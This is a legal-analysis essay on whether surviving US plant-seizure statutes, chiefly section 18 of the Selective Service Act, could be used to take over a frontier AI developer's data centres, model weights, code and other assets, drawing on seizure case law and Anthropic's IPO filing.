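# Why plant-seizure law fits poorly with frontier AI developers' assets

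## What a plant seizure is and what a frontier AI developer consists of

In a plant seizure, the United States government takes possession of a private factory, mine, railway or other business facility and operates it, usually temporarily and without becoming its owner. Presidents did this dozens of times during the two world wars and the Korean War, most often because a strike or other labor dispute threatened supplies the armed forces needed. Most of the statutes they used lapsed when the wars ended. A few remain in force, and the legislators who wrote them were thinking of steel, coal and munitions.

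A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A good deal of its value lies in files, in what its researchers know, and in computers that often belong to someone else. Whether the surviving seizure laws would let a government take over such a company depends on what some fairly ordinary words mean, including "plant", "facility", "article" and "possession".

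### The order, the refusal and the seizure

The main seizure statute still in force is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the act that brought back the military draft after the Second World War. It now stands as 50 U.S.C. § 3816, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section. The President does not need a war or a declared emergency to use it. Seizure comes at the end of a sequence:

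1. The President determines that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission (Congress has since abolished the Commission and moved its functions elsewhere).
2. A government agency places an order with a person or company operating a "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing them, and tells the recipient that the order comes under this section.
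3. The recipient has to put the order ahead of its other work, to whatever degree the President prescribes, and fill it on time.
4. If the recipient refuses or fails, the President may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility of such person" and have an agency operate it to produce what the government requires.
5. The United States pays "fair and just compensation", either for the goods or as rental for the facility.

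A company triggers step 4 by refusing outright, delivering late, delivering the wrong kind or quality of article, or declining to supply at the price it negotiated. If the two sides never agree on a price, the company must deliver anyway and accept whatever sum it later turns out to be owed. Wilfully refusing to fill the order or give it precedence is also a felony, for both the company and its officers, and carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

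A facility counts as capable of producing an article if it already does so, or if the President determines that it "can be readily converted" to that use, as a car factory might be to make tanks. Steel is the only industry the section singles out. Under a separate subsection, the President can require every steel producer in the country to set aside a share of its output for military orders, and can take the plants of any that refuse.

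Since 1973, the government has had to notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses of any order of more than $25 million and then wait through 60 days of session, during which either house can block the order by resolution. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that a single house cannot veto executive action, so the blocking resolution probably has no force, though the notice and waiting requirements may well survive. President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place section 18 orders in January 1991, just before the Gulf War. The notes to the Code list no matching delegation of the power to take possession.

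### Possession without title

Possession is physical control of a thing, and title is ownership of it. Section 18 gives the government only possession, which is why the payment for a seized facility is called rental. The government's position is roughly that of a tenant, except that the owner has not agreed to the arrangement. It may use the facility but not sell it, and it eventually gives the facility back.

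A seizure usually changed little about how a business ran day to day. The President signed an order directing a cabinet secretary or a military department to take over the plant, and an officer or official posted a notice there, sometimes raised a flag, and asked the managers to carry on. When Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, took over the coal mines in 1943, company officials went on running them as agents of the government. President Truman's order for the steel mills in 1952 left the companies' managements in place, collecting and paying out money in the companies' own names. The workers stayed too, and often the whole purpose of the seizure was to get them back to work. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office, but such scenes were rare. Once the dispute had ended, the government returned the plant to the company, which had owned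 it throughout.

This worked because taking physical possession of a mill gives control of it. Whoever holds the gate controls the output, the owner cannot run the same mill elsewhere during the seizure, and the people who know how to work it live nearby.

### Why the President needs a statute

The steel seizure also largely settled whether a President can seize plants on his own authority. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a national steel strike hours away, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his constitutional powers as President and commander in chief, and his lawyers conceded that he had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes then in force, including section 18. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice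 Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to seize must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Several justices who voted with Black reasoned more narrowly. Justice Robert Jackson, whose concurrence later courts have followed most, wrote that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and Congress had considered and rejected a general seizure power for labour disputes in 1947. Justice Tom Clark thought a President might have some power to act in a grave emergency where Congress had laid down no procedure. That leaves a little room for a seizure without a statute, but a government lawyer would be unwise to rely on it. In practice, a President who wanted to take over an AI developer would need a statute that covers what the developer has.

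### What a frontier AI developer has

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a convenient example because it has had to describe itself publicly. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, and Google is part of Alphabet, whose accounts combine AI with search, advertising and other businesses.

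The cover page identifies Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It lists industry code 7372, which the Commission uses for packaged software, and an address for the principal executive offices that includes a private mailbox number. These details have no legal effect under section 18, but they fit oddly with a law about plants and mines.

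A frontier AI developer's files include model weights, source code and data. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model. Source code is the human-readable programs the developer uses to train, run and test the model. Data includes the text, images and other material used to train models, along with records of how customers use the models. A thief or a government can copy any of these files perfectly without removing the original.

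Developers mostly protect such files as trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the law protects only while the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Google and OpenAI have each published the weights of some smaller models, so those are no longer secret. Trade secrets are a form of intangible property, meaning rights with no physical body, as are patents, copyrights, contracts and shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that state-backed hackers or insiders could gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models, that outsiders might take jobs there under false identities, and that somebody might pressure its employees to pass material on.

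Those employees are also an asset, though they appear on no balance sheet. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the filing in his newsletter, thezvi, notes that Anthropic had about 5,300 of them at the end of September 2026, with more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous twelve months. They also hold tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, such as which training runs failed and why, or which part of the code nobody should touch.

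Compute is the specialised chips and data centres on which a developer trains and runs its models. A cloud provider owns data centres and sells the use of them to others. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom for its computing infrastructure. On 10 November Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to 30 September 2027, and some of the payments run to 2045.

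Other totals are in circulation because Anthropic changed the filing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) pointed out that the table of contractual obligations was blank on 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November with a total of $895.4 billion, which left out $150 billion to $175 billion that the company thought it might pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

Anthropic's individual contracts give a better idea of who owns the machines. Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s tally of $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, all payable "regardless of actual usage", plus up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also reports an agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for up to $120.5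 billion over terms extending into 2029. These commitments are future debts rather than assets. In return, at least under the cloud contracts, Anthropic gets a right to use somebody else's chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The chips come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The outlet estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic therefore uses the same machines for production and research, which was seldom true of a coal mine. The gas-fired generators in a reported $3.4 billion agreement look most like traditional industrial plant. Observer mentions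 the agreement, citing a *Financial Times* report that Reuters could not confirm.

Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is most of what it had ever raised, which Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts at $141.1 billion up to the end of June. The November share sale and a private placement alongside it brought in a further $107.3 billion, though part of that went to existing shareholders who were selling.

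Anthropic's revenue comes from customer contracts and reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $25 million about every three and a quarter hours, and a section 18 order above that sum has to go before Congress. Customers pay largely for what they use and can leave at any time, while Anthropic's compute bills are fixed (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

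Secrecy matters more to these companies than patents and copyrights do, but they have both. A patent is an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and Google holds one on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Copyright protects source code much as it protects a book, but lawyers still argue about whether it protects weights, which no human writes. Anthropic also counts disputes over other people's copyrights in training material among its risks.

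Finally, a developer has subsidiaries and shares. Developers set up subsidiaries, which are separate companies that a parent owns, to employ staff and sign up customers abroad under local law. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Irish companies for European business, and much of Google's AI research takes place in London. Shares are units of ownership in the parent company. Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, while its founders and a trust hold special classes with extra voting power.

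| Asset | What the old statutes assume | Where the strain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only one party can have the valuable thing at a time | Anyone with access can copy the files and leave the original in place |
| Source code | An agency that holds the premises can run the operation | The code makes full sense only to the engineers who work on it |
| Data | What is inside the plant belongs to the plant's owner | Some of it belongs to, or concerns, other people |
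| Staff | The workforce stays with the plant | Researchers can resign, and rivals would hire them |
| Compute | The company that receives the order has the facility it uses | Cloud providers own many of the machines |
| Cash | The thing taken produces articles or materials | Money in accounts and securities produces neither |
| Customer contracts | Demand for the product will outlast the seizure | Customers can leave at any time |
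| Patents and copyrights | Control of a place is enough to make the product | These rights exist apart from any place |
| Subsidiaries | The facility is on American soil | They are separate companies under foreign law |
| Shares | The government runs the business and leaves its ownership alone | Whoever holds the votes chooses the directors |

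## What counts as a plant, mine or facility

An AI developer that received a section 18 order and did not want to fill it would probably begin by arguing that the section does not apply to it:

1. Section 18 gives the President power over plants, mines and other facilities, and over nothing else.
2. The facility must be capable of producing "articles or materials".
3. A company that does research and sells an online service produces neither.
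4. The government therefore cannot place a valid order with the company, and refusing an invalid order gives the President no right to seize anything.

The argument is logically valid, so whether it succeeds depends on what the statute's words mean. The company's case is weak on "facility", somewhat stronger on "producing", and strongest on "articles or materials".

### From "plant" to "other facility"

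Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, the forerunner of section 18, covered plants that made arms or supplies for the Army and Navy. It applied when the owner refused to accept government orders or give them priority. In June 1943, after a strike in the coal mines, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which extended the power to "any plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war effort. The 1943 act allowed seizure without the government having placed an order, if the President found that a strike or other labour disturbance was holding up the war effort and that seizure was necessary to keep the plant, mine or facility running.

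That power lapsed after the war. In 1948 Congress again required an order but kept the longer list, now worded "plant, mine, or other facility". It also replaced "equipped for" with "capable of", which is easier to satisfy.

Another seizure power still in force, 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), is worded more narrowly than Section 18. It lets the President take a "plant" that can "manufacture" arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that the government could readily turn into one, but only in time of war or when war is imminent. To use it against an AI developer, the government would have to persuade a court that a data centre is a plant and that training a model is manufacturing, neither of which it would have to show under Section 18.

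The company's lawyers would answer that "other facility" takes its meaning from the words before it in the list, so it covers only industrial places such as plants and mines. Courts do read lists this way. In *Yates v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had not destroyed a "tangible object", because the statute was about records and documents. But Congress put its own test in section 18, which depends on what a facility can produce, not on whether it looks industrial.

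Under Section 18, one capable facility is enough for a valid order, but if the company refuses the order, the President may take "any" of its facilities. A developer with one qualifying building could therefore have its other buildings seized too.

### The Montgomery Ward seizures

The fullest judicial argument about the words "plant, mine or facility" concerned Montgomery Ward, a retailer that sold by mail order and through more than 600 stores. It had about 70,000 employees and 30 million customers, and its catalogue listed 130,000 items, including farm machinery, clothes, drugs and groceries. It sold nearly $600 million of goods in the year to January 1944, and its own three factories made less than 2 per cent of them.

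Ward's quarrel with the government was about unions. After Pearl Harbor, employers and unions agreed to have no strikes or lockouts for the rest of the war, and in January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board to settle their disputes. The board could not enforce its decisions, but companies nearly always accepted them. By late October 1944 it and its branches had handled some 362,000 cases and referred only 31 to the President.

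In December 1943 Ward's contract with the union at its Chicago operations ran out. The company refused to renew it, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The board ordered a one-month extension while it looked into this, and Ward refused. In April 1944 about 5,500 employees went on strike. Roosevelt asked both sides to obey the board until the workers could vote. The union sent its members back to work, but the company still refused. On 25 April Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9438* (1944) directed the Secretary of Commerce to take over the Chicago properties.

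The government sued to stop Ward from interfering but returned the properties before the judge ruled, and the judge then dismissed the case. The union won the 9 May vote by a substantial majority.

The April order required the government to return the properties within sixty days of finding that it had restored "the productive efficiency of the plant", a phrase that fits a mail-order house poorly. The phrase fits Ward's Hummer factory in Springfield, Illinois, much better. Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take that factory in May on the same terms (*Executive Order 9443*, 1944). Hummer normally made farm equipment, but by then it was also making carburettors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft, so it was a poor test of the statute's limits.

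By December, Ward was defying the board in several more cities, and its Detroit workers were on strike. On 27 December Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of War to take Ward's properties in and around Detroit and in Chicago, St Paul, Denver, Jamaica (New York), San Rafael (California) and Portland (Oregon). In a statement that the American Presidency Project reproduces, he warned that workers in critical war plants might strike in sympathy and complained of "strikes by employers against their Government". The Army moved into most of the properties the next day, and when the manager at Royal Oak, near Detroit, refused to stay on, it dismissed him. Having learned from April, the government sued at once, asking the federal court in Chicago to declare the seizure lawful.

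### Two courts on "production"

Nobody in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945) paid much attention to the word "facility". Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, who ruled for Ward on 27 January 1945, repeatedly called the stores its "plants and facilities". He asked whether a business that only sold and distributed goods was equipped for their "production", and found no definition that included distribution in the several dictionaries he consulted.

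The government cited an earlier tax case in which a court counted workers' houses and an icehouse at a cotton mill as facilities for production. Sullivan replied that such cases might help if Congress had covered every facility whose operation was useful to the war effort, but it had covered only facilities equipped to produce useful things.

He also relied on *Ex parte Endo*, in which the Supreme Court had ruled weeks earlier that the government could not go on detaining Mitsuye Endo, a loyal Japanese American citizen. The Court had said that wartime laws restrict citizens only as far as is "clearly and unmistakably indicated by the language" the lawmakers used. On that approach, a court would read an unclear seizure power narrowly. Sullivan also held that the Constitution gave the President no power to seize the stores, and he admitted that he reached both conclusions reluctantly.

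The government appealed, and in June 1945 two of the three appeal judges reversed him. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), Judge Evan Evans took his definition of production from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal minimum-wage law, which defined it to include "handling, transporting, or in any other manner working on" goods. The 1943 act required the War Labor Board to follow the minimum-wage law in its decisions, so Evans thought "production" should mean the same in both. He added that Congress must have meant "production" to cover something that "manufacture" did not, and that courts should read war legislation generously.

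Evans also cited the 35,466 applications Ward had filed for priority supplies, in which the company stressed how much its customers in farming and war industry needed the goods. He found it hardly consistent for Ward to deny afterwards that it was engaged in production.

Some of this reasoning is weak. Congress wrote the minimum-wage definition to decide which workers the law protected, and a definition broad enough for that purpose may not suit a power to take people's property. Evans also counted children who collected waste paper and people who sold war bonds as engaged in production, a reading that seems to cover almost everyone in wartime America. Judge William Sparks dissented in two sentences, agreeing with Sullivan. Evans declined to decide whether the President could have acted without a statute.

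Ward asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. By then the war was over and the Army had returned the properties. In *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States* (5 November 1945), the Court set aside the appeal judgment and sent the case back to be dismissed as moot, since there was no longer a live dispute. It did not discuss the word "production". The four judges who had ruled on that word were split two to two, and no binding ruling survives, though lawyers can still quote both opinions for their reasoning.

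### What the 1948 wording changes

Congress settled part of the argument three years later, whether or not it had Ward in mind. Section 18, as the U.S. Code now sets it out, treats a facility as capable of producing goods even if it only "furnishes" them. A shop furnishes goods, so Ward's defence would be much weaker today. An AI developer's argument that it only supplies things and doesn't make them would also fail.

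Other changes help the company. The 1943 act covered anything useful to the war effort, which let Evans include farmers and households. Section 18 covers only military and atomic purchases. A general-purpose chatbot is not obviously one, though a version built for military networks might be. Section 18 also has its own definition of a capable facility, so a judge has little reason to borrow one from the minimum-wage law.

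Evans's point about Ward's paperwork still has some force. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that has sold its models to the military as important to national security will find it awkward to say it furnishes the military with nothing. But it may be furnishing a service, which section 18 does not mention.

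### An office, a data centre and an online service

A developer's office is a facility in ordinary speech, but it is much harder to argue that it produces articles. Researchers there write code and decide what to train, usually on machines housed elsewhere. An office alone would probably fall outside section 18 unless source code counts as an article. But if the developer also operates a qualifying data centre and refuses an order, the power to take "any" facility of that company could extend to the office. The company could reply that the President must operate any seized facility to produce the articles he wants, and that office work does not produce articles. The government would respond that engineers in the office run the training.

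A data centre that the developer owns fits the statute best. It is a large building full of machines, with its own power supply and cooling, and a training run there produces new model weights. Many developers rent their data centres, however, which raises a separate difficulty because section 18 refers to facilities "of such person".

That is production even by Judge Sullivan's standards. One dictionary he quoted defined "produce" as "to bring into existence" and gave producing "a result" as an example. The company's best case on the word "production" therefore favours the government here, and the company would have to argue that the output is not an article. If a file is an article, a data centre the company owns is about as good a target for seizure as a steel mill. Otherwise the data centre does calculations, which the statute does not cover.

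The rule about facilities that "can be readily converted" has the same limit. A data centre can switch quickly from one model or customer to another, but that helps the government only if the new output is an article or material.

An online service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is the worst fit. It runs across many buildings, some owned by other companies, and consists largely of software, accounts and contracts. The government can cite federal appeals court decisions that treat the internet itself as a "facility" of interstate commerce under various criminal laws. But Section 18 uses the word for something the government can take into "immediate possession" and pay "rental" for, which suggests a physical place.

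The service also delivers answers rather than goods. Congress knew how to include services when it wanted to. Two years after section 18, it passed the Defense Production Act, whose *Priority in contracts and orders* section in the U.S. Code covers "materials, services, and facilities".

The government could avoid some of this by ordering a physical product. Google already offers Gemini on servers that customers install on their own premises and can cut off from the internet. A server with a model on it is an article by any definition, and a developer that does not sell one might be able to start quite quickly. It is open to argument whether such a server would be a new product. In early 2026 the government wanted Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI treated it as contested whether that meant an existing product on different terms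 or a new one. The answer matters a good deal under the Defense Production Act but probably less under section 18, where the President decides whether a facility "can be readily converted".

### How a court would read it now

The government would say that its reading is an ordinary one. Congress used a broad word, "facility", and seizing private businesses is exactly what section 18 authorises, so this is not a large power hidden in a minor clause. It does not matter that nobody in 1948 had heard of a data centre. The Supreme Court said in *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998) that when a statute applies to situations Congress did not expect, this shows breadth, not ambiguity. Courts are also slow to second-guess a finding that Congress has left to the President, such as whether a facility is convertible.

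The company would say that words keep the meaning they had when Congress enacted them. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that "money" in a 1937 railway pensions law did not include stock options. The company would argue that in 1948 an article was a physical thing, and a place that produced articles was a factory or something similar. It would add that section 18 makes wilful refusal a felony, and that courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

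Several recent rulings favour the company. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use a 1944 public health law to halt evictions across much of the country. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it said that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) it held that a 1977 emergency law that lets the President "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. These rulings are much closer to Sullivan's method than to Evans's.

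It is less clear how far the major questions doctrine reaches into national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it there. He dissented in the tariff case, where three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The government would also argue that taking one data centre to fill a military order is not a major question, but taking over a company worth about $2 trillion based on the words "other facility" almost certainly is.

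The executive branch has recently read statutes more broadly than this. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the Trump administration took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel under laws that neither mention nor forbid government shareholdings. Intel was unlikely to sue because it had agreed to the deal, whereas a company facing a section 18 seizure would already have refused the government and would sue immediately.

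The government would have a respectable case if it ordered servers carrying a model and the developer owned the data centre, but the company should win if the order was for access to an online service. The company's officers could ask a court which case applied, but the President sets the delivery date, so they might have to decide whether to comply before the court ruled. An officer who refuses in the mistaken belief that the order isn't for an "article" risks three years in prison.

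## Whether model weights, source code and trade secrets can be seized

People who talk about seizing "the model" may mean a drive, the copy of the weights on that drive, or the information in the weights. The drive is a physical object with a serial number and an owner. The copy consists of tiny physical changes in the drive's memory cells. The information is a particular set of numbers in a particular order, which is the same on every drive that holds a copy and survives if one of those drives is destroyed. Source code divides in the same way, as do trade secrets such as training methods, except that some trade secrets exist only in people's heads.

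An agency that took over a data centre under section 18 would have the drives and the copies on them, although it might not be able to read any files the developer had encrypted. The developer would almost certainly have other copies elsewhere, so the agency would not have exclusive control of the information. A company that serves customers from several regions needs the weights in each one, and it could keep selling its model from the others after the agency took over one data centre.

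Congress did not define "articles or materials" in section 18, and no court seems to have applied the phrase to a computer file. But judges have had to decide under other laws whether software or data is a thing, and their answers conflict less than they appear to.

### Windows and the notes of Beethoven's Ninth

In *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to one for Microsoft in a patent suit over foreign computers that ran Windows. AT&T had a patent on a computer that encodes and compresses recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could do what the patent covered. American patent law generally doesn't apply overseas, but since 1984 it has been an infringement to supply a patented invention's "components" from the United States to be combined abroad. Microsoft sent foreign computer makers a master version of Windows, on a disk or by encrypted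 transmission, and they installed copies they made themselves.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared software in the abstract to the notes of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and a copy of it on a disk to the sheet music. She wrote that only a copy could be a component, because nobody can install an abstraction on a computer. She likened code without a medium to a blueprint, which may describe exactly how to build a device but is not part of it. AT&T objected that copying software takes almost no effort. Ginsburg answered that "easy or not, the copy-producing step is essential". Foreign companies had made the copies installed in the foreign machines, so Microsoft had not supplied those copies from the United States.

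Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought the master disk was like a warehouse full of components, and that software was more like the roller that makes a player piano play than the sheet music a pianist reads.

Government lawyers could use this decision. Weights on a drive are a copy in Ginsburg's sense, and chips can load and run them, so they look more like Windows on a disk than like a blueprint. The executive branch argued for this distinction in a brief supporting Microsoft. But the decision is about the word "component", which the justices read together with "combination", and Ginsburg expressly left open whether something intangible could be a component of a different kind of invention. The decision also helps the government little if it wants the information rather than a copy, because if each copy is a separate thing, an agency that takes one possesses only that one.

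### Digital models of teeth

A dispute over dental aligners raised the question of whether digital data count as "articles". ClearCorrect makes plastic aligners that straighten teeth in small steps. Its American company scanned models of a patient's teeth and sent the scans to an affiliate in Pakistan, where staff worked out the intermediate positions and sent digital models back over the internet. The American company 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners over them. A competitor, Align, complained to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can act against imported "articles" that infringe American patents. The Commission decided that the incoming data were articles and told both ClearCorrect companies to stop.

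In *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that specialises in patents, reversed that decision by two votes to one. Chief Judge Sharon Prost wrote that "articles" meant "material things", relying on dictionaries from around 1922, when Congress first used the word in that law, and on later ones, including a 1933 law dictionary. She also reasoned that the Commission could have customs officers turn an article away at a port or seize it, and that neither made sense for a transmission. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect industries built on new technology and that the Commission had applied it correctly to modern trade. The full court declined to rehear the case, and Newman dissented again.

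No decision helps an AI developer more. The dictionaries Prost cited are from about the same period as section 18, which dates from 1948 and had a 1940 forerunner, and section 18 is also a power to seize things. One of her sources, a 1924 federal tariff dictionary, noted that some provisions distinguished finished articles from materials that were only partly made. This suggests that "articles or materials" in section 18 covers finished goods and what goes into them, with no obvious place for data.

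Still, the ruling has limits, because much of Prost's reasoning concerned ports of entry and a tariff schedule that listed only physical goods, which have little to do with military purchasing. She also noted that these data had arrived electronically, not on a compact disk or thumb drive, so her decision would not cover a government order for a drive delivered by courier.

### The Goldman Sachs programmer

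On 5 June 2009, his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs, Sergey Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. The code ran a high-frequency trading system, which makes large volumes of trades based on split-second decisions. He was leaving for a start-up that had offered him more than $1 million a year to help build its own system. A federal jury convicted him of two crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

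Sergey Aleynikov was convicted under two laws for taking a bank's source code. One was the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" across state lines. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed both convictions. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that source code on its own was not goods, because Aleynikov had not taken anything physical from the bank.

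Earlier judges had required little in the way of a physical object. In 1966 the same court treated photocopies of a drug company's manufacturing papers as goods, but added that the law would presumably not cover a thief who memorised a secret formula and wrote it down after crossing the state line. Jacobs also cited a ruling from another circuit about codes that truckers used to obtain money at truck stops. The judges there held that the codes were information, not goods, because they were "simply sequences of digits", a description that would also fit model weights well.

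Jacobs did not decide whether the result would have been different if Aleynikov had carried the code out on a thumb drive. The Second Circuit came close to answering that question in 2013, in *United States v. Agrawal*. Samarth Agrawal, a trader at Société Générale, had taken paper printouts of code for the same sort of trading, and the court upheld his conviction.

The other federal conviction failed because the Economic Espionage Act then protected only trade secrets connected to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman never sold or licensed its trading system. Congress rewrote that phrase before the end of 2012 but did not change the word "goods".

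New York state then prosecuted Aleynikov under its own law on "secret scientific material", which prohibits making a "tangible reproduction or representation" of such material. Waisnor (2018), in *Another Decision In Goldman Code Theft Case*, quotes the methods the law covers, which include "electronically reproducing". A jury convicted him again, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, partly because he thought that code on a computer is not tangible until somebody prints it out. According to Orrick's *To Be or Not to Be* (2018), the intermediate appeal court replied that the copy had to be tangible but the code did not. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, agreed unanimously in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). Judge Eugene Fahey wrote that copying information onto a drive changes the drive physically and, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that the "representation occupies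 space".

The federal judges looked at what Aleynikov took, which was information, while the state judges looked at the copy he made on a hard drive in Germany through the same upload.

Section 18 is closer to the state judges' question, because it depends on what a facility can produce. A training run ends when a computer writes a file to a drive, and on Fahey's reasoning, writing that file makes something tangible. The government could use that reasoning to answer the objection that a data centre only does calculations. But New York's statute explicitly covered electronic copying, and a "tangible reproduction" is not necessarily an "article".

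The cases suggest that weights on a drive are probably an article and weights in transmission probably are not, so a government lawyer drafting a section 18 order would ask for a drive. Courts applying the stolen-goods law have treated the 1966 photocopies and Agrawal's printouts as goods, although the paper owed nearly all its value to the information on it. These decisions weaken the developer's likely objection that the order is a disguised demand for the contents, since the government could buy an empty drive elsewhere.

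### One terabyte

A drive holding a model's weights need not be large. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, would take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter and two terabytes at two bytes. DeepSeek-V3, published by a Chinese developer, is of similar scale. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, gives its size as 671 billion parameters and notes that DeepSeek used a one-byte number format in training. At one byte each, its weights take up about 671 gigabytes.

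A steel mill that cost as much as a frontier training run would be too big to fit on a ship. But ordinary shops sell one-terabyte drives that fit in a shirt pocket, and copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over 13 minutes.

Using the file is harder than carrying it. The holder would also need:

- Decryption keys. Developers encrypt weights, and a cloud provider may hold the key or the system may need two employees to approve its use. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to weights and that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It had thieves in mind, but the same controls would slow down an agency that had the building and not the cooperation of the people in it.
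- Serving software, meaning the programs that load the weights onto chips, turn text into a form the model can process, and schedule requests from many users. Free programs do this for published models. An unpublished design may need the developer's own code.
- Chips. The whole model has to sit in their memory while it runs. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 between them, so one eight-chip server could just hold the terabyte model and would have little room left for work. Two servers would be more comfortable for a small group of users, while serving a large military or the public would take far more. Weights prepared for Google's or Amazon's chips might also need conversion before they ran well on Nvidia's.
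- Documentation, such as which of several versions works best, with what settings, and where it tends to fail.
- Staff with tacit knowledge of the system.

How much these things matter depends on what the government wants the model for. Grogan argues that a government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it. But he is writing about open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run, often with instructions and working code. Seized weights might come without either.

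The essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier developer writing as jhallard, is more sceptical. jhallard argues that digital assets can change hands faster than steel but are "path-dependent and leaky". A rival's engineers know at once how to install new chips, but may struggle with an improvement designed around another company's architecture. In an invented scenario, the military obtains a developer's best model and finds that it still refuses some military requests because of how the developer trained it. An earlier model that the government obtained falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. jhallard disclaims any legal expertise, and the timing is a guess, though one informed by technical work at a frontier developer.

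Grogan and jhallard disagree less than they seem to, since running a model is much easier than improving it. Section 18 is better suited to running a model, because it is a way to get particular goods to the armed forces. A terabyte of weights that somebody can load and run might count as such goods, but the government can't order the ability to build next year's model.

### Laws that do cover information

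The Defense Production Act of 1950 defines "materials" to include information. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4552, the term now covers raw materials, articles, components, products and items of supply, as well as "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of" those things.

A developer would argue that Congress had to add technical information in 1950 because the word "materials" alone, as section 18 uses it, did not cover it. The government could reply that Congress was only spelling out what military buyers already meant by the word. The developer's argument is stronger, because people do not usually call information a material, and a court interpreting a criminal statute is unlikely to prefer the unusual meaning.

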